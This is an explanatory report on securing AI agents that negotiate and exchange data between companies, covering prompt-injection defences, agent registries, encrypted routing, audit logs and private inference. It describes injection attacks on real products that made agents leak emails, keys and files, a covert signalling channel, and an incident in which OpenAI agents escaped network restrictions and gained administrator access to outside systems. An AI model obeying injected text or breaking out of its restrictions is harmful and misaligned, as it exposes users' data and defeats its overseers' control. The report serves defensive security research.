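Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system of several agents can fail even if CaMeL protects each one. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague named Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the data from a database, and another sent messages. Someone had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

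The first agent and the coordinator both treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator included the summary, with its hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as a trusted instruction from its user. Its planning model read the hidden text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. All three agents used GPT-5.2.

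The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into trusted instructions and data hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. In their tests with five models, prompt injections succeeded in 12.9% of attempts without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because an attacker who knows how the agents pass on requests can target that weakness, as the demonstration did. But the researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about data, and a rule on who may receive applicants' details could have blocked the email. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

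The drug company's negotiator faces the same risk when it asks the search agent to look into a claim from the manufacturer's letter. If the negotiator pastes the claim into its request, the manufacturer is in effect writing part of the search agent's instructions.

A computer-checked proof gives stronger evidence for the basic design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models an attacker trying to learn the contents of private notes from an agent that has a planner, a quarantined model and labels. It proves that the notes don't leak, however the quarantined model behaves. But the result doesn't hold if the attacker can see the contents of requests the system refused. A platform should therefore report only that it refused an email, and keep the email's text in a log outsiders can't read.

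### The untrusted model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, turns these designs into a general principle. It argues that the platform should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system doesn't need to know whether a program is well behaved, because it checks every request to open a file or use the network. Likewise, software outside the agent should check every action against an explicit policy, and that policy should hold even if an attacker controls the model completely.

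The paper supports this with eleven attacks on real products. In each case it suggests controls outside the model.

| Product attacked | What happened | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made Copilot hide private emails in a link, which sent them out when the user clicked | Remove concealed data from links, ask before reading sensitive data |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document or website planted instructions in stored memories, which sent later conversations to an attacker | Keep outside text out of memory, limit which servers the app contacts |
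| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub page led the agent to copy personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Track data from one site to another |
| Claude Code | A code file made the agent send secret keys through a network command that needed no approval | Restrict commands and what the agent can put in them |
| Cursor | A support ticket made the code editor leak passwords and keys | Give access only to the current project's folders |
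| Devin, file access | A website made the agent publish its whole file system | Let the agent open only a few preset connections |
| Devin, stored secrets | A website made the agent send its secret keys to an attacker | Deny access to secrets by default, block unknown servers |
| Amp | Injected text made the coding agent change its own settings and run an attacker's commands | Prevent the agent from editing its settings |
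| DeepSeek | An uploaded file made the user's browser run a script that stole the login | Keep uploaded text separate from code |
| Command-line tools | Injected text produced control codes that could change the clipboard or send data out | Remove control codes from output |
| Claude, controlling a computer | A web page made the agent copy a hidden command and run it | Block copying from the browser to the command line |

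All eleven broke the rule that sensitive or untrusted information must not flow where the policy forbids it. This is good evidence that the products lacked basic protections, but weaker evidence that the proposed controls would be enough, because the researchers worked them out afterwards and did not rerun the attacks against them. The researchers also admit that several of the controls would be difficult to build; for example, nobody can list every safe website in advance.

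A very capable agent might find a way around the controls. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, working on internal training and evaluation tasks, escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The researchers reply that the restrictions were incomplete because nobody had properly limited what the shared service could do. This is true, but one could say the same after any escape. Their argument supports stricter controls, but it doesn't show that anyone can find every gap in time.

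### The case for more robust models

Rules outside the model cost money and block some useful work. Better training can prevent many attacks without either problem. In *ConVerse*, attempts to manipulate an assistant without a firewall on travel tasks succeeded in 55% of cases against GPT-5 and only 4% against Claude Sonnet 4.

Some decisions, such as whether a message contains "sensitive data", require an understanding of language. Rules also miss mistakes within permitted actions. In one of the failures that remained with the firewalls in place, a user asked the assistant to tell a manager that she was unavailable, and it included details of her holiday. The message went to the right person, and the other side had done nothing to cause the mistake.

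The position paper accepts that robust models are valuable but objects to relying on them alone, since attackers have repeatedly broken defences based on training. Robust models and labels deal with different parts of the licence negotiation. Labels can keep the formula away from the manufacturer even if the agent is completely fooled. But the agent must be allowed to discuss the deal, and only good judgement will stop it from sounding desperate.

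### When labels block too much

The main objection to labels is that they are too coarse, a problem the position paper calls label explosion. A model's output takes on the restrictions of everything in its context, so after a week of work the negotiator may have read so many restricted documents that it can't send the manufacturer anything. Even an ordinary offer of £2.6 million breaks the rule if the negotiator considered the £2.0 million minimum, because the offer then derives from a secret that the manufacturer may not receive.

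Researchers are looking for ways to measure how much each source influenced an output, for example by removing the source and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Until these methods are reliable, the company can split the work among several contexts and label individual messages instead of the whole conversation.

The platform can also make explicit exceptions through declassification rules, which release particular information derived from a secret. For example, it could let the agent send the manufacturer one price per round, in steps of £100,000 from £2.0 million to £3.0 million. That leaves 11 possible messages, so each can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of information. A written description of the formula would take thousands of bits, so it can't leak through the price in a few rounds. The minimum price can still leak, because a hijacked agent could offer £2.0 million.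 The company can prevent this by having the board fix the offer for each round.

Endorsement is the corresponding exception for untrusted data. For example, the platform might let the production schedule use a delivery date from the manufacturer's contract as trusted data once software has confirmed that it is a real date within the next two years. A digital signature can support such a decision, but it shows only who wrote the contract.

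For cases that no rule anticipates, the platform can ask a person, as long as it does so rarely. According to the position paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* makes the agent consider labels when it plans, which reduces these requests without reducing the number of tasks completed. The head of licensing could leave routine offers to the declassification rule and personally approve any message that draws on the formula.

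She also needs to see exactly what she is approving. In the 2024 attack on Copilot, a harmless-looking link contained the stolen emails, written in invisible characters. The platform should remove such characters before showing her the message, then send only the version she approved.

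## Routing, checking and recording messages between agents

Once the head of licensing has approved an offer, her agent must send it to the manufacturer's agent. The two agents can exchange messages directly, but first each has to find the other and decide whether to accept contact. Later, either company may need to prove what the agents exchanged. A mediator can help with all of this without computing anything from the secrets, and it doesn't need to read the messages for most of these jobs.

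| Job | What the mediator must see | What a dishonest mediator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce agents | Names, addresses and public keys | Hide an agent, or supply an impostor's address and key |
| Decide who may contact whom | Both identities and the contact rules | Admit a forbidden agent or turn away a permitted one |
| Forward messages | Destination, time and size | Delay, drop or repeat messages, and read any that lack encryption |
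| Check their form | The fields it checks, often the whole message | Copy the contents, or reject valid offers |
| Keep a record | Hashes and signatures | Leave out entries, or show each side a different history |

Agents can sometimes find each other without a mediator. Under A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a public file with its address and capabilities. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that search services can index these cards without a central directory. But A2A has no standard way for owners to specify who may contact their agents. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that lets them do this, built around a central registry called the provider.

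### Making contact through SAGA

Suppose the drug company uses SAGA to receive messages from the manufacturer's agent.

1. The head of licensing registers with the provider. An outside identity service confirms that she is a real person, and a certificate authority vouches for the key she will sign with. Agents cannot register themselves or their copies.
2. She registers her agent. This involves creating a long-term key pair and a batch of one-time key pairs for it, signing the public keys and the agent's network address, and uploading them. The private keys stay with the agent.
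3. She sets a contact policy, which lists who may approach her agent and how many one-time keys each may use. She allows the manufacturer's licensing agent five. If several rules match an agent, the most specific one applies.
4. The manufacturer's agent asks the provider for access. The provider checks the policy, sends the address, the public keys and a single one-time key, and reduces the allowance to four.
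5. The manufacturer's agent checks the head of licensing's signatures and connects directly to her agent over an encrypted channel. Each agent checks the other's certificate.
6. The agents derive a shared key from the one-time key and the long-term key of the manufacturer's agent, using the same gᵃᵇ method as a company and an enclave. The provider cannot compute it.
7. The drug company's agent uses the shared key to encrypt a token, which names the manufacturer's agent and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of messages, say ten.
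8. The manufacturer's agent attaches the token to each message. When the token runs out, it must ask the provider for another one-time key.

With these settings, the manufacturer's agent can send at most 50 messages before the head of licensing has to renew its allowance. If someone hijacks the agent, the head of licensing can block it from getting more keys. SAGA's token shows only that one agent may contact another. Unlike a delegation token, it doesn't show what an agent may do for its principal.

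The token's message limit also determines how much time the protocol adds. If a round trip to the provider takes t and the cryptography takes c, then sending m messages with Q messages per token adds

(t + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured c at 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, 100 messages would take an extra 15.7 seconds if each needed its own token, but only 1.6 seconds with ten messages per token. In their tests, with agents in Europe and Asia and a provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

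The researchers also tested SAGA against eight attacks. It stopped agents that connected without valid credentials, used an expired token, used another agent's identity or token, ignored the contact policy or tried to register copies of themselves. In the eighth attack, a malicious agent held a valid token, and its messages got through until the token expired. The slides of a later conference talk, *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), describe all eight attacks as "successfully mitigated", which somewhat overstates the result for the eighth.

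According to the slides, automated proof tools verified that SAGA authenticates agents and keeps their messages secret from an attacker who controls the network. The slides also state that SAGA does not aim to prevent prompt injection. It can't inspect messages for hidden instructions because the messages never pass through the provider.

### When the provider cheats

SAGA's guarantees assume that the provider follows the rules, although it may try to learn from the data it sees. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom had helped design SAGA, studied what happens if it doesn't by carrying out 16 attacks from compromised parts of the provider. A compromised provider could skip the identity check, so that nobody could trace an agent to a person. It could also claim to have revoked an agent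 that it had left active, give one-time keys to an agent that the policy excludes, or leak users' email addresses and login details.

A competitor who bribed the provider could therefore get an introduction to the drug company's agent, so the agent should keep its own list of permitted contacts as a second check. The provider still couldn't read the existing talks, because it never receives the private keys. This protection depends on an independent certificate authority. In the 2025 prototype the provider ran the authority itself, so a dishonest provider could have issued false certificates and impersonated either company.

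Laws and colleagues compared three main defences.

| Defence | How it works | Requests handled, compared with ordinary SAGA | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Several copies of the provider must agree on each operation, and 3f + 1 copies can tolerate f dishonest ones | About 1% | Any copy can leak the data it holds |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares requests and replies with changes in the database | About 95% | The monitor has to read decrypted requests |
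| Auditing | Users send test requests to which they know the correct answer | About 85% | The provider may treat the testers honestly and cheat someone else |

Replication is more practical for the licence negotiation than the 1% figure suggests. In a test with agents and servers on several continents, it increased the delay from 0.3 to 2.5 seconds, while the language models took 8 to 34 seconds to do their part of the task. A provider that serves a few valuable negotiations could use replication, but one that serves millions of agents probably could not.

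An audit might register two agents that are forbidden to communicate and check that the provider keeps them apart. If the provider cheats on a fraction α of requests and an audit always detects it, a round of m independent checks catches the provider with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. In the experiment, α was 0.3 and three useful checks ran every 15 seconds. Each round therefore had about a 66% chance of catching the provider, and detection took about 23 seconds on average.

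That calculation assumes the provider cheats everyone equally often. A bribed provider would more likely cheat only the drug company and answer other users' tests honestly, so those tests would not reveal the cheating. Monitoring suits this threat better because it covers every request, and in the experiment it caught every attack after a short delay. But the monitor also sees the login details in those requests, so the company would have to trust one more party with them. None of the three defences stops the provider from leaking data it already holds.

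### Agents that attest to each other

A SAGA registration links an agent to a person but doesn't show which software the agent runs. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with four separately verifiable parts, covering the agent's developer, its code package, its operator and the setting in which it runs. An intruder who takes over the operator's systems can't change the developer or code package named on the card, because those parts need other signatures. The agent's advertised skills and tools also carry signatures from whoever supplied them. A requester can check these signatures before contacting the agent, whereas an ordinary agent directory may list whatever an agent claims about itself.

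A signed card doesn't prove that the listed code is running, so InterSAGE has the two agents authenticate through mutual attestation. If each agent checks the other's evidence directly, no outsider has to learn that they are about to negotiate, but each company must know which versions of the other's software to accept and how to verify evidence from the other's hardware. An attestation service can do this work for both, but it learns which companies are preparing to deal with each other, and a dishonest service can vouch for a false agent.

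InterSAGE is a position paper that leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work. The evidence for SAGA's narrower design is therefore much stronger. The two designs could complement each other, since the drug company would want to know both who is responsible for the manufacturer's agent and what software the agent runs.

### A router that cannot read the traffic

The negotiator also needs outside tools, such as the chemistry database, and may reach them through a router that holds the subscriptions. An ordinary router reads every query and reply. *TrustedARI* describes a way for the router to supply its credentials and collect its fee without reading the queries or replies.

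The method splits an encryption key k into two random-looking shares, so that k = k₁ ⊕ k₂. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. In a four-bit example (real keys are far longer), if the agent's share is 0110 and the router's is 1101, the key is 1011. Either share alone fits all 16 possible keys equally well, so it reveals nothing about k. With multi-party computation, the agent and the router can use the key together without either seeing the whole key.

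1. The agent and the router act together as a single customer and open an ordinary encrypted connection to the database. Each holds a share of the connection's secrets.
2. The router gives the agent its shares of the keys that protect the opening messages. The agent can now read the database's certificate and check that the router has contacted the right service. The router can't substitute a cheaper one, because it never has the complete keys.
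3. The two jointly derive one key for requests and another for replies. The request key stays split. For the reply key, the agent first commits to its own share and then receives the router's, so only the agent can read replies.
4. The agent and the router fill in a request template. The agent supplies the description of the compound and the router supplies its access credential. They encrypt the combined request without showing each other these parts, and padding hides their exact lengths.
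5. The router forwards the encrypted request and passes back the encrypted reply. The agent decrypts the reply and reports the figure on which the bill depends, such as the number of tokens used.
6. The agent adds a zero-knowledge proof that this figure appears in the right field of the encrypted reply. The router can check the bill but sees nothing else.

In step 3, the agent commits to its share before seeing the router's, because choosing it afterward could help the agent cheat on the bill. The database needs no new software, because the connection is an ordinary one from its side.

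Hiding the parts of the request and their lengths added an average of 0.19 seconds of computation and 0.58 megabytes of traffic. The paper reports the added traffic as a 1.36% increase, which implies that the joint computation exchanged over 40 megabytes without it. That much traffic is acceptable for an occasional database search but a heavy load for an agent that makes thousands of small requests.

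The design assumes that the agent and the router follow the protocol, even if they try to learn each other's secrets or choose inputs that benefit themselves. The basic guarantee does not cover a router that deviates from the protocol. The database also reads the full query in order to answer it. With TrustedARI, one fewer company learns about the compound, but the drug company still has to trust the database's owner.

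### Checking the form of messages

A mediator that can read messages can enforce rules about them. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange where every message has a declared type, such as a call for proposals, an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, and each type has a fixed set of fields. Gateways check the sender's identity, limit how often it can send, and reject messages that don't fit their type. Another component decides how long to wait for competing offers. If the drug company invited several manufacturers to bid, the company could take the first valid offer or wait for all of them.

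In a 12-hour test with 12 agents, the exchange handled 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds and no noticeable slowdown. But the agents were simple scripts without language models, and in the two-minute tests of the strictest policy no agent accepted an offer. The results show that the exchange can carry typed messages reliably. The paper says the format also reduces the threat of prompt injection, but the researchers ran no attacks to test this. An offer includes a field for conditions, and if that field accepts free text, an attacker can put instructions in it.

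*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested a similar idea with real language models. It proposed a proxy, a program that sits between two agents and checks each message against the rules of the negotiation. The proxy returns a message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer made out of turn. If a message only looks unwise, such as an offer worse for its sender than the last one, the proxy forwards it with a note.

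In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite preferences. If each took all of the good it preferred, they would earn 400 points together, whereas an even split would earn 300, or 75% of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models.

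| Model | Condition | Reached a deal | Average share of maximum, when they reached a deal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message types | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed types and proxy | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
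| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message types | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed types and proxy | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Adding the proxy made the smaller model's results much more consistent. For the larger model, the change in consistency was small enough to be chance, and the average fell slightly. Fixed message types increased the number of deals by less than the table shows. The researchers read the smaller model's three conversations that were recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreement, which their software had missed. Both models are weak by current standards, so stronger agents may gain less from this kind of checking.

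The researchers also ran a sealed-bid auction in which each bidder does best by bidding its true value. The bidder with the highest value won every time, but it bid exactly that value in all 30 runs with one model and in only one of 30 with the other. A proxy can check a bid's form and timing, but it can't check whether the bid is honest without knowing the bidder's private value, which the bidder has good reason to hide.

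Albayaydh and Zhao's proposed message format for auctions also includes a commitment. A bidder computes the hash c = H(v, r) of its bid v and a random string r, and sends c before the deadline. When it reveals v and r later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the bid hasn't changed. But in their format the first message also contains the bid, which only the auctioneer may read, and a dishonest auctioneer could pass it to a favoured bidder. Sending only c before the deadline would prevent this.

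### Encryption or inspection

With end-to-end encryption, only the two agents can read a message, so a dishonest mediator can't copy the drug company's formula. But an honest mediator can't stop the formula from being sent or find the hidden instructions in the manufacturer's draft contract. SAGA has this limitation, while LLM-X's gateways read the messages they check.

The mediator can instead carry encrypted messages, while each company checks them on its own side, before encryption or after decryption. Abdelnabi and colleagues built firewalls that work this way. The firewalls make the company's data less detailed before its agent receives it, and reduce incoming messages to forms. The researchers tested them on buying property and insurance as well as on the travel tasks. Across all three areas, the firewalls cut the success rate of attempts to extract private facts from GPT-5 from 84.7%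 to 10.2%, and of attempts to manipulate it from 60.4% to 3.4%. They protected Claude Sonnet 4 less well, cutting the success rate of extraction attempts from 72.9% to 16.8%.

About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation worked because the other side proposed something that fitted the form but didn't suit the user, mostly extra insurance. The manufacturer could similarly propose an exclusive licence for 20 years, since 20 is a valid number of years. It could also enter a false production capacity. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that removing persuasive language may make a false offer harder to recognise, because the agent loses clues that might have made it suspicious.

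Endpoint checks protect the company that runs them but don't reveal what happens on the other side. For example, the drug company may want evidence that the manufacturer's agent screens messages before storing them. The manufacturer could provide this through remote attestation. Alternatively, both companies could send their messages through a checking program in an enclave that the mediator hosts. Each company would examine the program, verify its attestation and encrypt messages so that only the program could open them. The program would check each message and re-encrypt it for the recipient, so the mediator's staff could not read it.

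Even then, the decision to block a message can reveal confidential information. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a harmless message to signal 0 and a forbidden one to signal 1. If the mediator can see which messages go through, nine messages are enough to identify one of about 300 possible minimum prices. To prevent this, the enclave could replace each blocked message with a dummy of the same size, which the recipient discards. The enclave also collects both sides' unencrypted messages in one place, so a flaw in its chip or program could expose them all.

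The mediator could instead check only a message's metadata, such as its type, sender, deadline and size, and leave the contents encrypted. This is enough to reject a late offer or one sent out of turn. Zero-knowledge proofs could extend such checks to the contents. TrustedARI uses one to prove a single billing figure, and a similar proof might show that an encrypted offer contains only a price in an agreed range. A proof about the meaning of a long contract would be much harder, because nobody has an exact rule for what counts as a malicious sentence.

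| Where the check takes place | Who can read the message | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own side | The two companies | Secrets on the way out, instructions on the way in | Neither side can see whether the other runs its checks |
| Enclave hosted by the mediator | The two companies and the checking program | The same, under rules that both have accepted | A flaw in the chip or program exposes both sides |
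| Outside of the message only | The two companies | Late, repeated or out-of-turn messages | Secrets, instructions and lies within the contents |

For the licence negotiation, checks on each company's own side are the best starting point. The drug company has the most reason to prevent its own leaks and knows best which facts are sensitive. It can combine these checks with a mediator that inspects only each message's metadata. An enclave is worth its extra risk when the companies need a neutral party to apply a rule to both.

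### A log that keeps the formula secret

Suppose the manufacturer receives the formula, ends the talks and later sells a suspiciously similar medicine. The drug company needs to prove what it sent and when, but publishing its messages would reveal the formula. The two companies need a record they both accept, but Omega's log covers only actions within one company's platform.

A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes. For each message mᵢ, the sender picks a random string rᵢ and computes cᵢ = H(rᵢ, mᵢ). The log entry eᵢ contains cᵢ, the time, the names of the sender and recipient, and their signatures. The log then computes

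hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

so each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. If someone changes entry 3, h₃ changes, and so does every later hash.

| Entry | What happened | What the log contains | What the drug company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both sides accepted a confidentiality agreement | Hash of the agreement, both signatures | Agreement and random string |
| 2 | The manufacturer offered £2.4 million | Hash of the offer, both signatures | Offer and random string |
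| 3 | The drug company sent the formula | Hash of the formula, both signatures | Formula and random string |
| 4 | The manufacturer ended the talks | Hash of its message, both signatures | Message and random string |

To prove its case, the drug company gives the formula and its random string to a court-appointed expert. The expert computes the hash and compares it with entry 3. If they match, the manufacturer's signature shows that it acknowledged receiving this exact formula. Everyone else sees only the hash. Before signing, the manufacturer's agent should compute the hash from the file it received, because otherwise it could acknowledge a file it never got.

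As in selective disclosure, the random strings prevent anyone from guessing a short message, such as the offer in entry 2, from its hash. They also help with deletion, because if the talks fail and both companies destroy the offer and its random string, the hash left in the log can no longer be used to guess the price. But neither company can then use that entry as evidence, so they need to agree on how long to keep the strings.

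The chain alone doesn't stop whoever keeps it from rewriting all of it. A dishonest mediator could remove entry 3 and recalculate the later hashes, and the shorter chain would look valid. To detect this, both companies can sign the latest hash after every message and keep a copy of it, which takes only 32 bytes with a common type of hash. They can also compare their copies, in case the mediator has shown them different histories.

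InterSAGE uses a chain of this kind, and the agent signs its actions with a key that the core of its operating system protects. Zou and colleagues previously used a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together, but transaction delays and fees limited where it could run. Without a shared ledger, someone still has to keep copies of the latest hash. The two companies can do this for each other when their interests conflict. If both wanted to hide an exchange of patient records, they could rewrite the log together, so an auditor or another outsider should also hold a copy.

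A log can't show what the agents exchanged outside it. It also doesn't show that the manufacturer used the formula, or that the trial results the manufacturer received were true.

### What metadata still reveals

Encryption hides what the agents say, but a mediator can still learn a lot from metadata (who communicates, when and how much).

SAGA's provider doesn't carry the messages, but it knows which agent asked to contact which. An agent's identifier consists of the user's email address and a name for the agent, so a name like "licensing" also reveals the agent's purpose. The provider can estimate how active the talks are from the requests for one-time keys. If each token allows ten messages and the manufacturer's agent asks for a new key only when it has used them all, its fifth request shows that it has sent 40. A higher limit per token would reveal less to the provider, but it would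 let a hijacked agent send more messages before needing another key.

TrustedARI reveals to its router which service the agent uses, when it makes requests and how large its bills are. Every entry in the tamper-evident log names both companies, because the log is meant to show who sent what. The mediator can keep the log private and give outsiders only the latest hash, but it still has access to the names.

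The company can reduce this exposure, though usually with some drawbacks. It can give its agents neutral names, pad messages to a standard size and send dummy messages at regular times. A relay can hide network addresses from the mediator, as in Apple's service. The company could also ask its law firm to register the agent. Law firms deal with many companies, so their contacts reveal less about any one client. The law firm would then know about the talks, but it probably knows already, and it owes the company a duty of confidence.

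## Letting a neutral model work on both sides' secrets

A mediator can carry, check or record messages without computing anything from their contents. But two questions in the licence negotiation depend on secrets from both companies. The first is whether any price suits both, given the drug company's £2.0 million minimum and the manufacturer's £3.0 million budget. The second is how much the formula is worth to the manufacturer, which depends on the compound and on the manufacturer's plant and costs. The manufacturer would rather not show its plant and costs to a company that may later work with a competitor.

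### Comparing two secret prices

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which is richer without revealing their wealth. The price question has the same form, and multi-party computation can answer it. A common method for two parties, called garbled circuits, uses a program made of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Suppose the companies count prices in steps of £10,000, from zero to £10.23 million. That gives 1,024 possible prices, so each fits into ten bits.

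1. The companies agree on a circuit that takes ten bits from each of them and outputs 1 if the budget is at least as high as the minimum.
2. The drug company picks two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the four possible results, each with the matching pair of input keys, and shuffles them.
3. It sends the manufacturer the encrypted gates and the keys for its own ten bits. The keys are random, so they don't show which bits they stand for.
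4. The manufacturer gets the keys for its own bits by oblivious transfer, a method that lets it take one key from each pair without seeing the other key or showing which one it took.
5. The manufacturer now has one key for each input wire, so it can open exactly one result at each gate. That result is the key for the gate's output wire, which it uses at the next gate.
6. The drug company reveals which final key means "yes", and the manufacturer passes on the answer.

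The circuit needs only a few dozen gates, so the exchange is quick and takes little computation. The basic method relies on both companies following the steps. A dishonest drug company could prepare a circuit that outputs the first bit of the budget instead. Stronger versions prevent this but require more computation.

No version can make a company enter its true figure, and some outputs reveal the other company's figure. Suppose the circuit also sets a price halfway between the two figures. The drug company learns the price, p = £2.5 million, and knows its own minimum, m = £2.0 million, so it can work out the budget as 2p − m = £3.0 million. If the circuit instead picked a random price between the two figures, the drug company would learn only that the budget is at least as high as the price. The halfway rule also gives the drug company a reason to overstate its minimum. If it enters £2.8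 million, the price rises to £2.9 million, but if it enters £3.1 million, which is above the budget, the companies lose a deal that would have suited both.

### The cost of judging a document

A language model can attempt judgements that nobody can write down as a circuit, such as what a compound is worth to a particular factory. Because the model is itself a very large calculation, cryptographers can run it on hidden inputs. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that do this. The largest conventional model that any of them ran under full protection, in 2024, had 13 billion parameters. Public models have since passed a trillion.

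This kind of protection slows a model's large matrix multiplications relatively little. Most of the slowdown comes from the small steps between them, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. These steps need exponentials, divisions and comparisons, which the parties can compute only through many rounds of messages or heavy computation on encrypted numbers.

The researchers used published results to project how long a model with 70 billion parameters would take to run. The table gives the time per token, which is a word or part of a word.

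| System | Who must cooperate | Published time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected time per token, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer that prepares keys | 23 to 38 seconds | About 2 minutes, plus the preparation of 1.4 terabytes of keys |
| PUMA | Three servers that do not collude | 2.7 minutes | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 14 minutes | About 2.3 hours |
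| NEXUS | Two parties, with one computing on encrypted data | About 28 minutes | About 4 hours |

At these speeds, a one-page assessment of 500 tokens would take about 16 hours with the fastest system, not counting the keys, and about 12 weeks with the slowest. Moving one set of SIGMA's keys would take another 20 minutes on a fast local network. A one-word verdict would take much less time, but models usually answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens.

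Das and colleagues put the total overhead at a thousand to a hundred thousand times that of ordinary use, an even wider gap than Forough and colleagues reported. The systems make such different assumptions that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, so the table is more useful for judging the scale of the overhead than for ranking the systems.

Recent progress has been incremental. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, with keys 20% to 24% smaller. Even the largest speedup would only cut the larger model's 16 hours to about 11. The design also needs two servers that don't collude, and it can use each set of keys only once. By comparison, Bodea and colleagues found that an enclave barely slows a model down.

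Cryptography can hide the formula while the model works on it, but making it faster wouldn't stop the model from writing the formula into its answer.

### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model in place of a trusted third party, an arrangement it calls a trusted capable model environment. The participants agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the allowed inputs and outputs. The drug company could submit the formula and the manufacturer a description of its plant. The model might then be prompted to rate how well the plant could make the compound, and be allowed to output only a whole number from 1 to 5.

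The arrangement has to meet three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What could go wrong in the negotiation without it |
|---|---|---|
| No retained state | The model keeps nothing from one use to the next | The formula turns up in an answer to the manufacturer's competitor |
| Controlled information flow | Data enters and leaves only by agreed routes, and the participants can verify this | The operator adds a line to the prompt that asks for the compound's structure |
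| A trustworthy and capable model | The model can do the task and treats both sides as they expect | The model favours one company or misjudges the chemistry |

To show what full compliance could mean, the researchers imagine a chip with the model built into it. The participants X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprint, enclose it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to erase its memory. In practice, the participants would use an enclave. The GPUs available in early 2025 had no built-in way to guarantee that their memory was cleared, so an operator had to restart the machine between uses.

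To verify everything the enclave runs, the companies need access to the code and the model's weights. But anyone with the weights can test attacks privately until one works. A closed model avoids this, but the companies must then trust the firm that supplies it.

The proposal also gives up mathematical proof. A garbled circuit computes an exact function, and its security rests on well-studied mathematical problems. A question in ordinary language may have no exact meaning, so nobody can prove that the model always answers it correctly or that the answer reveals nothing else. The researchers accept that their guarantees are weaker and recommend cryptography for small, well-defined tasks.

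Their own experiment supports this division of work. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, each coloured with a three-colour scheme, and asked it to check whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It was a light model even then, and current models would probably do much better. But the researchers also noticed that models were more likely to write a correct program for the check than to do it correctly themselves. In the licence negotiation, a short program or a garbled circuit should compare the prices, and the model should judge only the documents.

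### A working version

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system of this kind on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU, both in confidential mode. In its simplest use, one party supplies a document and a list of details to protect, and others ask questions about the document in ordinary language.

1. The enclave hashes the document and signs the hash, so nobody can later claim that it used a different document.
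2. A model writes an answer. It always generates the same number of tokens, because the time it takes could otherwise show how long the answer is.
3. A separate monitor model checks the answer against the list of protected details.
4. If the monitor finds a leak, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without the protected details.
5. The enclave releases the answer with a signed record of how it was made.

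For the answer in step 2, the record is

s = Sign(H(prompt, s₁, s₂, answer), n),

where s₁ is the signed hash of the document, s₂ is the signed hash of the model's weights and n is a nonce. Similar records cover the monitor's verdict and any rewriting. The manufacturer could use them to confirm that the agreed model produced this answer from the document the drug company submitted. They don't show that the document is truthful.

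The model in step 2 also has special training. Ordinary training against attacks uses a list of hostile questions, so it may miss attacks that nobody listed. Latent adversarial training instead changes the model's internal activations h by a small amount δ, chosen to make a leak as likely as possible. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to prevent the leak even under that pressure:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P(leak | h + δ)) + β × (distance from the original model).

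The first term becomes large when a leak is likely. The second keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was before.

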